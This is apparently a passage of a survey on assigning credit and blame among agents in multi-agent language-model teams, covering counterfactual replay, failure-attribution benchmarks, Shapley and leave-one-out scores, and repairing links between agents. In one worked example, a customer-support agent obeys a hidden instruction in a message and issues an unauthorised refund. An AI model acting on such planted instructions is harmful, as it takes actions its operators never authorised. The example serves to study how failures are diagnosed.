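*Q*(*a*) − *Q*(∅) = [*Q*(*a*) − *V*] + [*V* − *Q*(∅)].

C3 estimates the first bracket. The second measures how much the team needs this agent to write something. It is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it does not affect their ranking, but it differs between agents. In the units example, the team always fails if the Extractor sends nothing. Removal therefore gives its metric message +0.80 and its imperial message +0.20, while C3's target values are +0.06 and −0.54. A developer who compared agents by removal could give high credit to an agent that writes poor messages in an essential role.

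Chen and colleagues prove that more runs cannot eliminate this offset. They also show that it is at most the range of rewards the later agents could expect, multiplied by a measure from 0 to 1 of how much removing the message changes what those agents read. A language model hardly ever writes an empty message, so this measure is close to 1 when later agents read the message word for word. The offset can then be large if the outcome is sensitive to what they read.

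In a three-agent team tested on 150 problems, the offset for the Reasoner had an average size of about 0.16 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Sometimes the team did better with the Reasoner's message and sometimes without it. On 52 problems where the message strongly influenced the answer and the alternatives differed in value, the offset's average size was 0.20, but its signed average was only +0.02 because positive and negative cases mostly cancelled. Some of this spread must be sampling noise, since each figure comes from a small number of runs. Replacing the message with a placeholder gave much the same results as deleting it.

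### Estimating credit without extra rewards

C3 has to obtain a real reward for every continuation. This is cheap when a program checks a number, but expensive when people or a long series of tests judge the result. *COSAC* avoids the extra rewards by fitting a model to runs the team has already completed. Its basic model assumes additivity:

*R* ≈ φ₁(*a*₁) + … + φₙ(*a*ₙ),

where φₖ is the contribution of agent *k*'s action. An agent's credit has two parts. The direct part is its own term minus the average of that term over the actions it might have taken. The indirect part is the change in the later agents' expected terms, because they may act differently after reading its message. To estimate the indirect part, COSAC has the later agents write new messages and scores them with the fitted model.

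The target is the same quantity *A*(*u*) that C3 estimates, but the estimate can be biased if the reward is not additive. *COSAC* proves a bound on this bias that grows with the errors in the fitted model and with how strongly an agent's action changes what later agents do. If the model fits the reward exactly, the bias is zero.

In the failed run of the units example, the additive model leaves out the interaction term of −0.16. COSAC can include it by adding a term for each combination of two agents' actions. This makes the fit exact and changes the Calculator's credit from −0.64 to −0.80.

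An experiment tested these pairwise terms with an exclusive-or game, which has the same structure as the units example. Two agents each choose one of four numbers, the second agent sees the first agent's choice, and the team earns 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. Fitted to 64 noisy runs, the additive model explained 18% of the variation in new runs, and the model with pairwise terms explained 64%. The pairwise terms also reduced the mean squared error in the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. When the reward was purely additive, they raised this error from 0.03 to 0.10, because the model had more terms to estimate from the same data.

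A biased model can still be more accurate than a few unbiased continuations. In another game, where four agents' interactions were as strong as their individual effects, COSAC's additive model had a mean squared error of 0.92, compared with 1.76 for C3. C3 also learned more slowly than MAGRPO in these games, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. The experimenters gave every method the same number of rewards, and C3 used many of its rewards on continuations. As a result, C3 made 12 policy updates in the exclusive-or game while the others made 60. Chen and colleagues' two-agent team did not have this problem because the same eight answers provided credit for both agents.

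Using COSAC with language models requires reducing each message to one of a few categories. In a test on ten multiple-choice science questions, the category was the answer an agent chose. When the reward depended on the four agents agreeing on the right answer, COSAC averaged a reward of 0.72 during training, compared with 0.66 for MAGRPO and 0.56 for C3. In a test on ten programming tasks, an encoder sorted the messages of a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer by similarity, and the model included pairwise terms. COSAC averaged 0.95 during training and MAGRPO averaged 0.87, but one task accounted for 81% of the difference, and the two methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 runs.

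Sorting messages into categories seriously limits COSAC's usefulness for assigning blame. Two plans that differ in one wrong digit may well fall into the same category, and COSAC would then give them the same direct credit. The number of pairwise terms also grows quickly. A team of ten agents with four categories each has 40 individual terms and 720 pairwise ones.

### From training signal to blame score

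The experiments with C3, CCPO and COSAC tested how well the scores trained agents or matched a calculated value, but not whether they identified the agent responsible for a failure. Their treatment of additivity still matters for blame. C3 does not assume it, COSAC can replace it with a model of the interactions, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* acknowledges that removing one agent can give a biased measure of its contribution when interactions are highly nonlinear.

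The quantity that C3 estimates also has a useful property. When messages come one after another, the expected reward after one message is the expected reward before the next, so the exact scores for a whole run form a chain in which everything between the ends cancels:

*A*(1) + … + *A*(*K*) = *R* − E[*R*],

where *K* is the number of messages. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the actual reward and the expected one, even when the reward is not additive. But the way they divide it depends on who spoke first. The next table applies this to three failures. In the first two, each agent makes its mistake 10% of the time, independently of the other.

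| Failure | Agent that acts first | Agent that acts second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bugs | Programmer A: −0.81 | Programmer B: 0 | −0.81 |
| Unchecked report | Writer: −0.09 | Checker: −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Units mismatch | Extractor: +0.06 | Calculator: −0.80 | −0.74 |

The two programmers made the same mistake, but Programmer B gets no blame because the program was already certain to fail. The Writer gets little blame because the Checker would usually have caught the error. If the Calculator had chosen its unit before the Extractor, their scores would have been −0.64 and −0.10. In each case, the interaction term goes entirely to the agent that acts second. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over all orders, but a conversation happens in only one order, and an agent cannot reply to a message that does not exist yet.

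C3 shares COMA's problem with habitual mistakes because it draws the alternatives from the agent's own policy. Its score also averages over what the later agents might do, so it measures how promising a message was, not what followed in this particular run. The Extractor therefore gets a positive score even though the run failed.

Scoring every message also becomes impractical in long runs. To score all ten messages in a chain, with four alternatives per message and four continuations per alternative, the agents would have to write about 760 messages. This number grows with the square of the chain's length, so a single sequence of 4,000 steps would require roughly 128 million. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the company Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.6 system can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. In a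 run of that size, a developer could test only a few suspicious messages.

For those few messages, the developer can also write the alternatives, since a restart works just as well with a developer's message if the trace is the state. In the units example, the Extractor never labels its numbers, so C3 would never try a labelled one. A developer could insert the same metric number with its unit and let the Calculator continue. If the Calculator reads the label, the success rate rises from 80% to 100%. The developer could not have found this repair by comparing the Extractor's usual messages.

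## Diagnosing a failed run by changing one step and running it again

C3 restarts runs to train agents. A developer can also restart a failed run to explain the failure, by going back to a suspicious step, changing it and letting the rest of the team continue. If the task now succeeds, the step mattered. Researchers usually define the cause of a failed run this way, although many of their methods only analyze the trace without rerunning anything.

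### Finding the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the task in its usual form. Given the trace of a failed run, a method must name the agent and the step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This step is called the decisive error, and if several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. The paper's benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of language-model agents. Human annotators chose the labels by reading the traces, and were sometimes unsure. Nobody ran the corrected versions, so a high score shows that a method agrees with the annotators about what would have happened.

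In 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Later methods improved on this. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, had a language model first narrow the failure down to part of the trace and then look for the step there, which raised step accuracy by up to 24.27%. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a model to rank steps using the internal activations of a language model that reads the trace. *ReCast* beat the strongest earlier method by 5.65 percentage points on one half of the benchmark and 9.19 on the other. Naming the step is still harder than naming the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports markedly lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compares.

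*Who&When Pro* (2026) replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, injected an error there and let the runs continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three language models as judges on 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. GPT-4.1 and o3 date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

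These scores are much higher than 14.2%, but they come from different runs, and injected errors may be easier to spot. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step separately and so cannot check it against the rest of the run. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another system in the benchmark. In the text-game runs, the agent's reasoning was also missing from every step after the injected error, which gave a second clue to where the error was. Two small language models trained on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% to 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning. The judges without this training lost at most 9 points.

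Xu and Gao also used a benchmark called AFTraj, which mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced on their own. The table shows how often each method found the first faulty turn.

| Method | 108 injected failures | 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that reads one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier that uses a language model's activations | 77.8% | 30.9% |
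| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

On natural failures, which are the ones developers have to explain, the two language models found slightly more than half of the faulty turns, and the trained classifiers did much worse. Differences in the tasks complicate the comparison with injected failures, since all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of task.

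Some failures have no faulty step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs of agents that use tools and set 12 aside because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A method that always names a step would have blamed an agent in all 12.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah carries out the change instead of asking a judge to imagine it. Causal Agent Replay offers five ways to intervene at a chosen step:

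- have the agent decide again from the same prompt (resampling)
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the history that the agent reads
- use a different model from that step onwards

The steps before the change stay the same, and the agents choose every later step again. Because their choices may differ each time, Shah repeats the rerun and estimates how often it ends in failure, with a confidence interval.

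Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision the agent has already made, and resampling can show this. If the agent often decides against the refund when it repeats the decision step, but nearly always issues the refund once it has decided to, the decision step is the one to investigate.

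Resampling a step also changes the later steps, so an early step that made no difference can appear important just because going back to it gives a later agent another chance. The next table shows how often resampling would rescue each of three failures discussed earlier. As before, the programmers, the Writer and the Checker each make a mistake 10% of the time.

| Failure | Restart at the first agent's step | Restart at the second agent's step | Step that Shah's rule selects |
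|---|---|---|---|
| Two bugs | 81% | 0% | Programmer A's |
| Unchecked report | 99% | 90% | Checker's |
| Units mismatch | 74% | 80% | Calculator's |

In the units mismatch, restarting at the Extractor's step rescues 74% of runs, mostly because the Calculator also chooses again. Shah therefore selects the point of commitment, which is the latest step where resampling has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero.

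This rule discards useful information. In the unchecked report, it selects only the Checker, although the Writer gave the wrong figure. A developer can recover more by subtracting neighbouring entries in the table. The differences are the scores that C3 estimates, and they assign the Writer a small part of the blame.

The selected step can also depend on how many reruns the developer does. Suppose resampling a late step would rescue the run 5% of the time. With ten reruns from that step, there is a 60% chance that none succeeds, and the rule would then select an earlier step. With several hundred, at least one would almost certainly succeed, which would move the point of commitment to the later step.

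Shah tested the method on two synthetic models, each a small set of random choices with a known cause. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome. The method identified that step and found no significant effect at the step after it. The other was the joint failure of two steps that Shah used to check the Shapley values. These tests show that the calculations work when the cause is known, but not how well the method finds the cause in a real team of language-model agents.

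### Replacing a step with a corrected one

Resampling can only produce actions that the agent might have chosen. If the Calculator always assumes imperial units, resampling its step never rescues the run, for the same reason that COMA assigns no blame to habitual mistakes. Restarting at the Extractor's step would still rescue 10% of runs. With enough reruns, Shah's rule would therefore select the Extractor, even though the Calculator's habit makes the team fail nine times in ten.

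A developer can avoid this problem by writing a better action, or having a language model write one. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for single agents. For each step of a failed run, a language model receives the step, its context and feedback about the failure, and proposes three small corrections. The step gets a responsibility score of 1 if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise. If several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

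Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%:

| Task | Failed runs | Repaired | How they judged the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 173 | Prediction |
| Python programming | 488 | 201 | Execution |
| Difficult web questions | 146 | 32 | Prediction |
| Medical browsing | 335 | 149 | Prediction |

The researchers could run the corrected programs, but for the other three tasks a model predicted whether the correction would have worked, so 354 of the 555 repairs are predictions. The programming figures also contain an error, since 523 successes and 488 failures add up to 1,011, more than the stated total of 947 problems.

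The results also show that one can repair a run without knowing what went wrong. On the programming tasks, Self-Refine, which asks the model to criticize and revise its own answer, repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow. Self-Refine made larger changes and did not try to find the step responsible for the failure.

*AgenTracer* (2026) uses replay to create training data. It replaces actions in failed runs with correct ones to find the decisive error, and creates more examples by injecting faults. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that the model trained this way has 8 billion parameters and that its training set contained about 2,500 labelled failures. The trained model picks a step by reading the trace, without any reruns. On Who&When, it outperformed large models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%. Other agent systems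 performed 4.8% to 14.2% better when they received its feedback, which is good evidence that the feedback is useful for repair.

DoVer combines reading the trace with rerunning part of it, for teams where one agent directs the others. Bonagiri and colleagues describe it as dividing the trace wherever the team made a new plan, then having a language model read the parts and suggest what went wrong. DoVer tests the suggestion by editing a plan or message at a saved checkpoint and resuming the run. This takes fewer reruns than testing every step, but it can find the real cause only if the language model suggests it. The team's software must also be able to save and restore checkpoints.

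When AgenTracer changes a step, it generates the whole run again, so the steps before the change may also come out differently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) mentions that the Who&When Pro paper raises this objection. Who&When Pro replays the earlier steps exactly for this reason, but its paper doesn't report how often they change in AgenTracer's runs.

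### A step that can be repaired may not be at fault

All these methods look for a change that makes the failed run succeed. A good enough change can often do this even at a step where nobody made a mistake, so finding one does not show that the agent at that step did something wrong.

Suppose a Formatter sits between the Writer and the Checker, and its only job is to lay out the report. The Writer gives a wrong figure, the Formatter copies it, and the Checker approves the report without reading it. If a developer replaces the Formatter's output with a version that contains the right figure, the run succeeds. But the replacement corrected the Writer's mistake, so the success is weak evidence that the Formatter did its own job badly.

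The definition of a decisive error has the same weakness if taken literally. In many tasks, the agent that acts first could have written the complete solution and told the others to submit it. Changing its message would then rescue the run, so its step would always be the decisive error, because no earlier step could. The definition therefore has to count only steps where the agent did something incorrect, as the one in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* does. But somebody then has to decide what the agent should have done, just as somebody has to choose the default action in a difference reward.

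CausalFlow's preference for small edits helps because it rules out replacing a short message with a full solution when a smaller correction works. But a small edit, such as correcting one figure in the Formatter's output, may not fix a mistake made at that step.

A step may also be faulty even though correcting it alone does not make the run succeed, as with the two programmers whose modules both contain bugs.

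Luck can also make a harmless step look responsible. Suppose a developer suspects the Extractor and replaces its message with an identical one. The Calculator then chooses its unit again, and 80% of the time it assumes metric and the run succeeds. In three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. Under CausalFlow's rule that one success is enough, the developer would almost certainly blame the Extractor, even though the replacement changed nothing.

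Rerunning the unchanged step as well and comparing the two success rates solves this problem. By this measure, adding the unit to the Extractor's number raises the success rate by 20 percentage points if the Calculator reads it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's REFLECT method includes similar checks. It adds a repair message to a recorded conversation and compares the result with what happens when it adds a harmless message or a repair at the wrong step.

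### Giving both runs the same luck

Even with such a control, separating a small effect from chance can take many reruns, and their average doesn't show what would have happened in the run that failed. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel et al., 2026) addresses both problems by reusing the random numbers from the original run.

A language model scores every possible next token (roughly, a word) and then chooses partly at random. One way to do this is to add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest total. Surio and colleagues compute these random numbers from the token's position in the run, identified by turn, line and place in the line. When they change one turn and continue, each later position gets the same random numbers as in the original run. The model picks a different token there only if the change has altered the scores enough to give another token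 the highest total. Counting by turn and line keeps the two runs aligned even if the new turn is longer.

Surio and colleagues call the altered run a twin. If *D* is the difference in outcome between the two runs,

Var(*D* with shared luck) = (1 − ρ) · Var(*D* with independent luck),

where ρ measures how strongly the outcomes of the two runs are correlated. In their experiments ρ averaged 0.57, so sharing the luck removed more than half of the variance. It helps most when the changed decision hardly matters, because the twin then tends to repeat the original run and the difference is exactly zero. With independent luck, the two runs might end differently for unrelated reasons. In favourable cases, detecting an effect half as large takes twice as many pairs of runs, instead of four times as many.

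One experiment tested this on an agent that answers questions with a search tool. It used 128 reruns for each of 1,036 decisions to measure how much the decision helped or hurt. Among decisions with more than a negligible effect, a single comparison between two runs with independent randomness had the wrong sign 21.7% of the time. When the two runs shared the same randomness, this fell to 6.9%. The experiment involved one agent that made at most four searches, and its purpose was training, so it is not yet clear how well such paired runs would explain failures in large teams.

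In the units example, reusing the failed run's random draw changes the answer. Suppose the Calculator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and assumes metric if the number is below 0.8. In the failed run it drew 0.93 and assumed imperial. If the Extractor now writes imperial and the draw stays at 0.93, the Calculator still assumes imperial and the team succeeds. With a fresh draw, the same change would have succeeded only 20% of the time.

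The twin confirms that the Extractor's choice made a difference in this run. If the alternatives come from the Extractor's own policy, its average score for this run is −0.1, as under COMA. Averaged over all the runs in which the Extractor writes metric, the score is +0.06, as under C3. A developer who wants to explain one failure may prefer the score of −0.1, but using it means judging the Extractor by a random number that nobody could have known. Using the same random numbers in both runs makes the comparison more precise, but it doesn't make it fairer to judge the Extractor in hindsight.

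A twin also depends on how the program turns random numbers into choices. If the Extractor's new message had made the Calculator more likely to assume metric, a different but equally valid way of sampling from the same probabilities could have changed the choice in this run. The developer also needs control over the model's random numbers, which providers of hosted models may not offer.

### Checking that the replay is faithful

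A rerun is only useful if it starts from the same state the original run was in. C3's test teams could rely on the recorded text alone, but many deployed agents also work with files, databases and other programs. A developer can save a snapshot of all these and compare its hash, a short code computed from the contents, with the hash of the restored copy. If the hashes match, the snapshot and the restored copy contain the same recorded data.

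Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this is not enough. They took snapshots at 24 points in a test environment where tool calls fail at random. A fixed script chose all the actions, so no language model could add its own randomness. The hashes matched every time, but the restored run differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed.

The cause was the random number generator. A program draws its random numbers from a long sequence determined by a starting number, called the seed. The original run had already used part of this sequence before the snapshot. The restored run had the same seed but started the sequence from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 restored runs matched the originals.

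A developer could easily miss such an error. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, because they all restarted the sequence in the same place. The final grades also matched in every case, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. Real agents might respond to a failed call by trying something else, so the experiment doesn't show how often such an error would change their results.

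Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains a failure by replay should publish a replay certificate, a measurement of how well restored runs agree with a reference run when nothing has been edited. The reference has to be the live run or one rebuilt by repeating all the earlier steps, not another copy of the snapshot. What the certificate must show depends on the claim:

- For a claim about what would have happened in this particular run, the restored run should match the original step by step when both use the same random numbers.
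- For a claim about how often a change helps, individual runs may differ, but restored and original runs should have the same average result, within a margin chosen in advance.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that no replay method they know of, including Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow and DoVer, reports such a measurement. Requiring it seems reasonable, because a developer can get it by rerunning the unedited trace, which is also the control needed to rule out luck. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have yet to apply their full standard to a team of language-model agents.

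Repeating a run exactly may be impossible with a hosted model. In one test, identical requests with the same seed to a model run by another company produced different responses in all four comparisons. On a server the researchers controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, but Shah also reports that hosted models can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. For such models, a developer can usually make claims only about averages.

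Rerunning a failed run is harder when its tools have real effects. If the customer-support run had used a live payment system, every rerun could have issued another refund. Shah's demonstrations therefore use imitation tools and don't cover real ones. A developer could also play back the results recorded in the original run, but an altered run may make a new request that has no recorded result. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, warn that hidden state, irreversible operations and changes in outside services limit what replay can show.

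Correcting a message does not undo the damage it has already done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the program, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work. If a developer edits an early message but leaves the damaged files in place, the rerun may fail because of those files. To measure the message's full effect, the developer also has to restore the files to their state before the message was sent.

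### The case for reading the transcript

These difficulties are a good reason to use judges that only read the trace. Such judges need no snapshots, can't issue a second refund, and work on old runs whose tools no longer exist. They also need much less compute, because a judge can read a trace in one pass, while the compute needed to restart a run from every step grows with the square of the run's length, as it does for C3.

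Long traces are difficult for judges too. *DCFA* cites results from Who&When in which step accuracy averaged about 15% for traces of ten steps and fell to nearly zero for traces approaching 100. Its method uses a language model to map how the steps depend on one another and then predict how the run would have ended if particular steps had been correct. This raised step accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. However, the method requires the correct answer to the task, and its predicted outcomes may be wrong.

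A judge can also mistake something that often accompanies failure for its cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an analysis of 150 traces in which failures to verify work were common even in successful runs. A judge that reads only a failed trace could easily blame that lapse. Correcting it and running the rest again might show that it made no difference.

Judging and replay work well together. As in DoVer, a judge can select a few suspicious steps and replay can test them, so the developer doesn't have to rerun the trace from every step.

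Reading the trace can also reveal things that no rerun would show. A judge that reads the Extractor's prompt can see whether the Extractor ignored an instruction to label its numbers. A rerun with the unit added would succeed just as often whether or not the prompt contained that instruction.

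## Removing, replacing or reconnecting agents in a deployed team

A replay can help explain one failure, but a developer who runs the same team every day also wants to improve its average performance. The developer then has to decide which agent to remove, switch to a different model or give better instructions. Averaging over many tasks also reduces the effect of luck.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, measured how much such changes help or hurt. Write *v*(*S*) for the team's average score after a change to every agent in the group *S*, and *v*(∅) for its score with no changes. The leave-one-out score of agent *i* is

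φᵢ = *v*({*i*}) − *v*(∅).

A positive score means that changing the agent helps the team. The difference reward uses the opposite sign because it subtracts the altered outcome from the actual one. Lu and colleagues compared these scores with Shapley values, which also account for the effect of changing agent *i* when some of its teammates have changed too.

### Four changes and four ways to connect a team

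Lu and colleagues tested four ways of changing an agent:

- remove it
- ask a language model to judge how the team would have done without it
- keep its role and prompt but run it on a different model
- rewrite its prompt with an automatic optimizer

The teams worked on crafting items in a game like Minecraft (PlanCraft), office tasks such as scheduling and email (WorkBench), research questions about a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five specialists, all running on GPT-5.4. On the programming team, for example, only the Coder could edit the program and only the Tester could run it.

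Each team also came in four versions. In the independent version, the agents did not communicate. In the decentralized version, they shared their findings with one another after each round. The centralized version added an orchestrator, which gave each specialist a subtask and wrote the final answer. The hybrid version had both an orchestrator and direct links between the specialists. Lu and colleagues used 100 tasks from each benchmark to compute the scores and another 200 to check whether acting on the scores improved the team.

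Having a judge model predict the effect of removing an agent used less than a fifth as many tokens on PlanCraft as actually removing it, but the prediction was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually by predicting success when the smaller team failed. The stronger judge, GPT-5.4, overestimated the smaller teams more than GPT-5-mini did. These errors are a reason to be cautious about other predicted outcomes, including the predicted repairs that make up most of CausalFlow's successes.

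### Importance depends on the change

To see whether importance was concentrated in a few agents, Lu and colleagues calculated each agent's share *p*ᵢ of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs, and then the normalized entropy

*H* = −(1/log *n*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

This is 0 if one agent has all the importance and 1 if all *n* agents have equal shares. The table gives the results for Shapley values on PlanCraft.

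| Change | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Imagine the removal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Replace its model | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Improve its prompt | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In the two versions with an orchestrator, removing agents concentrated importance on the orchestrator, because the specialists depend on it for their subtasks and for the final answer. Replacing models spread importance much more evenly, because the team still has an orchestrator after its model is replaced. In the decentralized version, which has no orchestrator, replacing models instead gave more concentrated scores than any of the other changes.

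A developer should therefore measure the effect of the change they intend to make. An earlier method used removal scores to choose which agent's prompt to improve. Improving that one prompt led to an average success rate of 44.2% across the benchmarks and team versions. When Lu and colleagues instead chose the agent by the measured effect of improving its prompt, the average was 48.0%.

Removal scores are more useful for deciding which agent to remove. On WorkBench, removing the agent with the highest score raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. But on BrowseComp-Plus, removing even one agent made the team worse.

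### Leave-one-out scores and duplicate agents

For a team of six, exact Shapley values require results for 64 combinations of changed and unchanged agents, while leave-one-out scores require only seven. The two methods ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on the type of change, and leave-one-out scores used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. Changing the agents in the order of either ranking had nearly the same effect on the team.

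Part of this agreement is easy to achieve, because both methods put an essential agent at the same end of the ranking. When Lu and colleagues kept that agent unchanged and compared only the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average.

Agreement was much weaker on WorkBench, where the correlation was 0.10 to 0.50. Two agents on that team had the same job, handling customer records and email. Removing one made little difference because the other could do the work, so both had leave-one-out scores near zero. The Shapley value also counts cases where one is already absent and the other is needed.

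Jiang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. The team still scores 14 if any one of them is removed, so each agent has a leave-one-out score of 0, but a Shapley value of 14/3. In a team of three that answered medical questions, the rank correlation between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values was 0.575, and it fell to 0 when they duplicated every agent. Leave-one-out scores can also miss a mistake that two agents both make, just as difference rewards missed the two programmers' bugs.

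Jiang and colleagues propose reading the trace instead of rerunning the team. A language model maps which earlier statements support each part of the final answer, and a calculation then divides the credit for each part among the agents that made those statements. On the same medical questions, the resulting ranking correlated with the Shapley values at 0.814. The test was favourable because the three agents worked separately and their answers were simply combined. The map also depends on the language model's judgement, and in one case the map omitted an agent that had given a correct diagnosis on its own.

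### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

All these scores depend on what the developer measures. Lu and colleagues tested MDTeamGPT, a team that imitates a medical consultation, on one set of questions about diagnosis and another about medical ethics. They replaced each agent's model in turn and found that the agents' ranking for ethics was nearly the reverse of their ranking for accuracy.

Replacing the Specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain for any agent. Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered both scores, an exception to the reversal. Lu and colleagues then replaced the models of three agents that seemed to harm the ethics score while adding little to accuracy. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy stayed the same. When they instead removed three agents, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points.

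The Specialist's original model therefore helped a little by one measure and did the most harm by the other. A developer has to decide which outcomes count as failures before calculating blame.

### Why an indispensable agent may not be at fault

A large drop in performance after removing an agent shows that the team depends on it, not that the agent works badly. Suppose a team succeeds 60% of the time, would succeed 90% of the time with a competent orchestrator, and can't succeed at all without one. Removing the orchestrator lowers the success rate by 60 points, but its poor work lowers it by only 30. If the orchestrator became competent, the drop from removing it would grow to 90 points, while the loss from poor work would fall to zero.

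Removing an agent, like deleting its message, compares it with nobody, while blame compares it with an agent that does the job properly.

An agent that does nothing useful can escape blame. *Agent That Matters*, an earlier version of Lu and colleagues' work, studied MetaGPT, a team that writes software. The Product Manager was essential, while the QA Engineer, whose job is to check the software, had a negligible or negative effect. A tester that misses every bug would have a removal score of zero because the team does equally well without it, even though a developer might reasonably blame it for every bug that reaches the user.

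Jiang and colleagues also found agents that added little to an answer but could ruin it if someone corrupted their output. A developer should protect such an agent carefully, but its position in the team does not make it responsible for past failures.

Removing an agent can help even if that agent followed its instructions. For example, two agents with the same job may both send an email that the customer should receive only once. Removing either agent would solve the problem, but the mistake was to give them the same job without telling them how to share it.

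### Changing the link instead of the agents

The methods so far consider changing the agents but not the connections between them. In the units example, the simplest repair is to change the connection. The developer could require a unit in every message that contains a length, and have the team's software return any such message without one. Both agents would keep their habits, but the Calculator would no longer have to guess the unit. As long as it read the unit in the message, the mismatch would disappear.

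| Change | Team's average score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | – |
| Remove the Extractor | 0 | −0.74 |
| Remove the Calculator | 0 | −0.74 |
| Tell the Extractor always to use metric | 0.80 | +0.06 |
| Tell the Calculator always to assume metric | 0.90 | +0.16 |
| Tell both to use metric | 1.00 | +0.26 |
| Require a unit in every message | 1.00 | +0.26 |

The removal scores are equal and reveal nothing about units. A developer following the prompt scores would start with the Calculator, which would leave the team failing 10% of the time. Telling both agents to use metric also works, but only because it gives them a shared convention. Nothing in the separate scores would lead a developer to require a unit. Earlier in this example, a labelled number appeared only when a developer had already thought of it and used it as a default action or test message.

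A rule about messages applies to whichever agents use the link, so it would still work if the developer replaced both the Extractor and the Calculator. It also protects against a new Calculator that assumes imperial units by default, as long as it reads labels. One could still count the rule as a change to the Extractor, which now writes something new, because the line between changing an agent and changing a link is partly a matter of convention.

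### How often the connections matter

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analyzed the 1,642 traces mentioned at the start. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking. Misalignment makes up about a third of the failures. An agent may withhold information, ignore another agent's input or fail to ask for clarification, as the Calculator did when it guessed a unit.

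Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair teams without changing the agents' underlying models. Two changes to the design of a software-writing team raised its success rate by 9.4% and 15.6%. A new arrangement of agents in another framework, AG2, gave mixed results. The researchers warn that better communication rules are often not enough.

Other evidence also suggests that many failures occur between agents. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) cites a study that traced three quarters of the failures analysed in code-writing teams to the boundary between the planner and the coder. Such figures depend on how researchers classify failures, since an unclear plan could count as the planner's mistake or as a problem with the handover.

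Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, avoided this ambiguity by dropping, delaying or altering messages between agents while leaving the agents unchanged. Of the 15,882 runs in which such a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. When part of a message went missing, as the unit does in the example, about three quarters of the failures occurred without an immediate warning sign.

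The experiment also compared two remedies for the same faults. One rearranged the team so that later agents often had another route to the lost information, and it rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs. The other changed the language model and rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. Zhou and colleagues created the faults deliberately, so these results show how much damage a broken link can do, but not how often links break in ordinary use.

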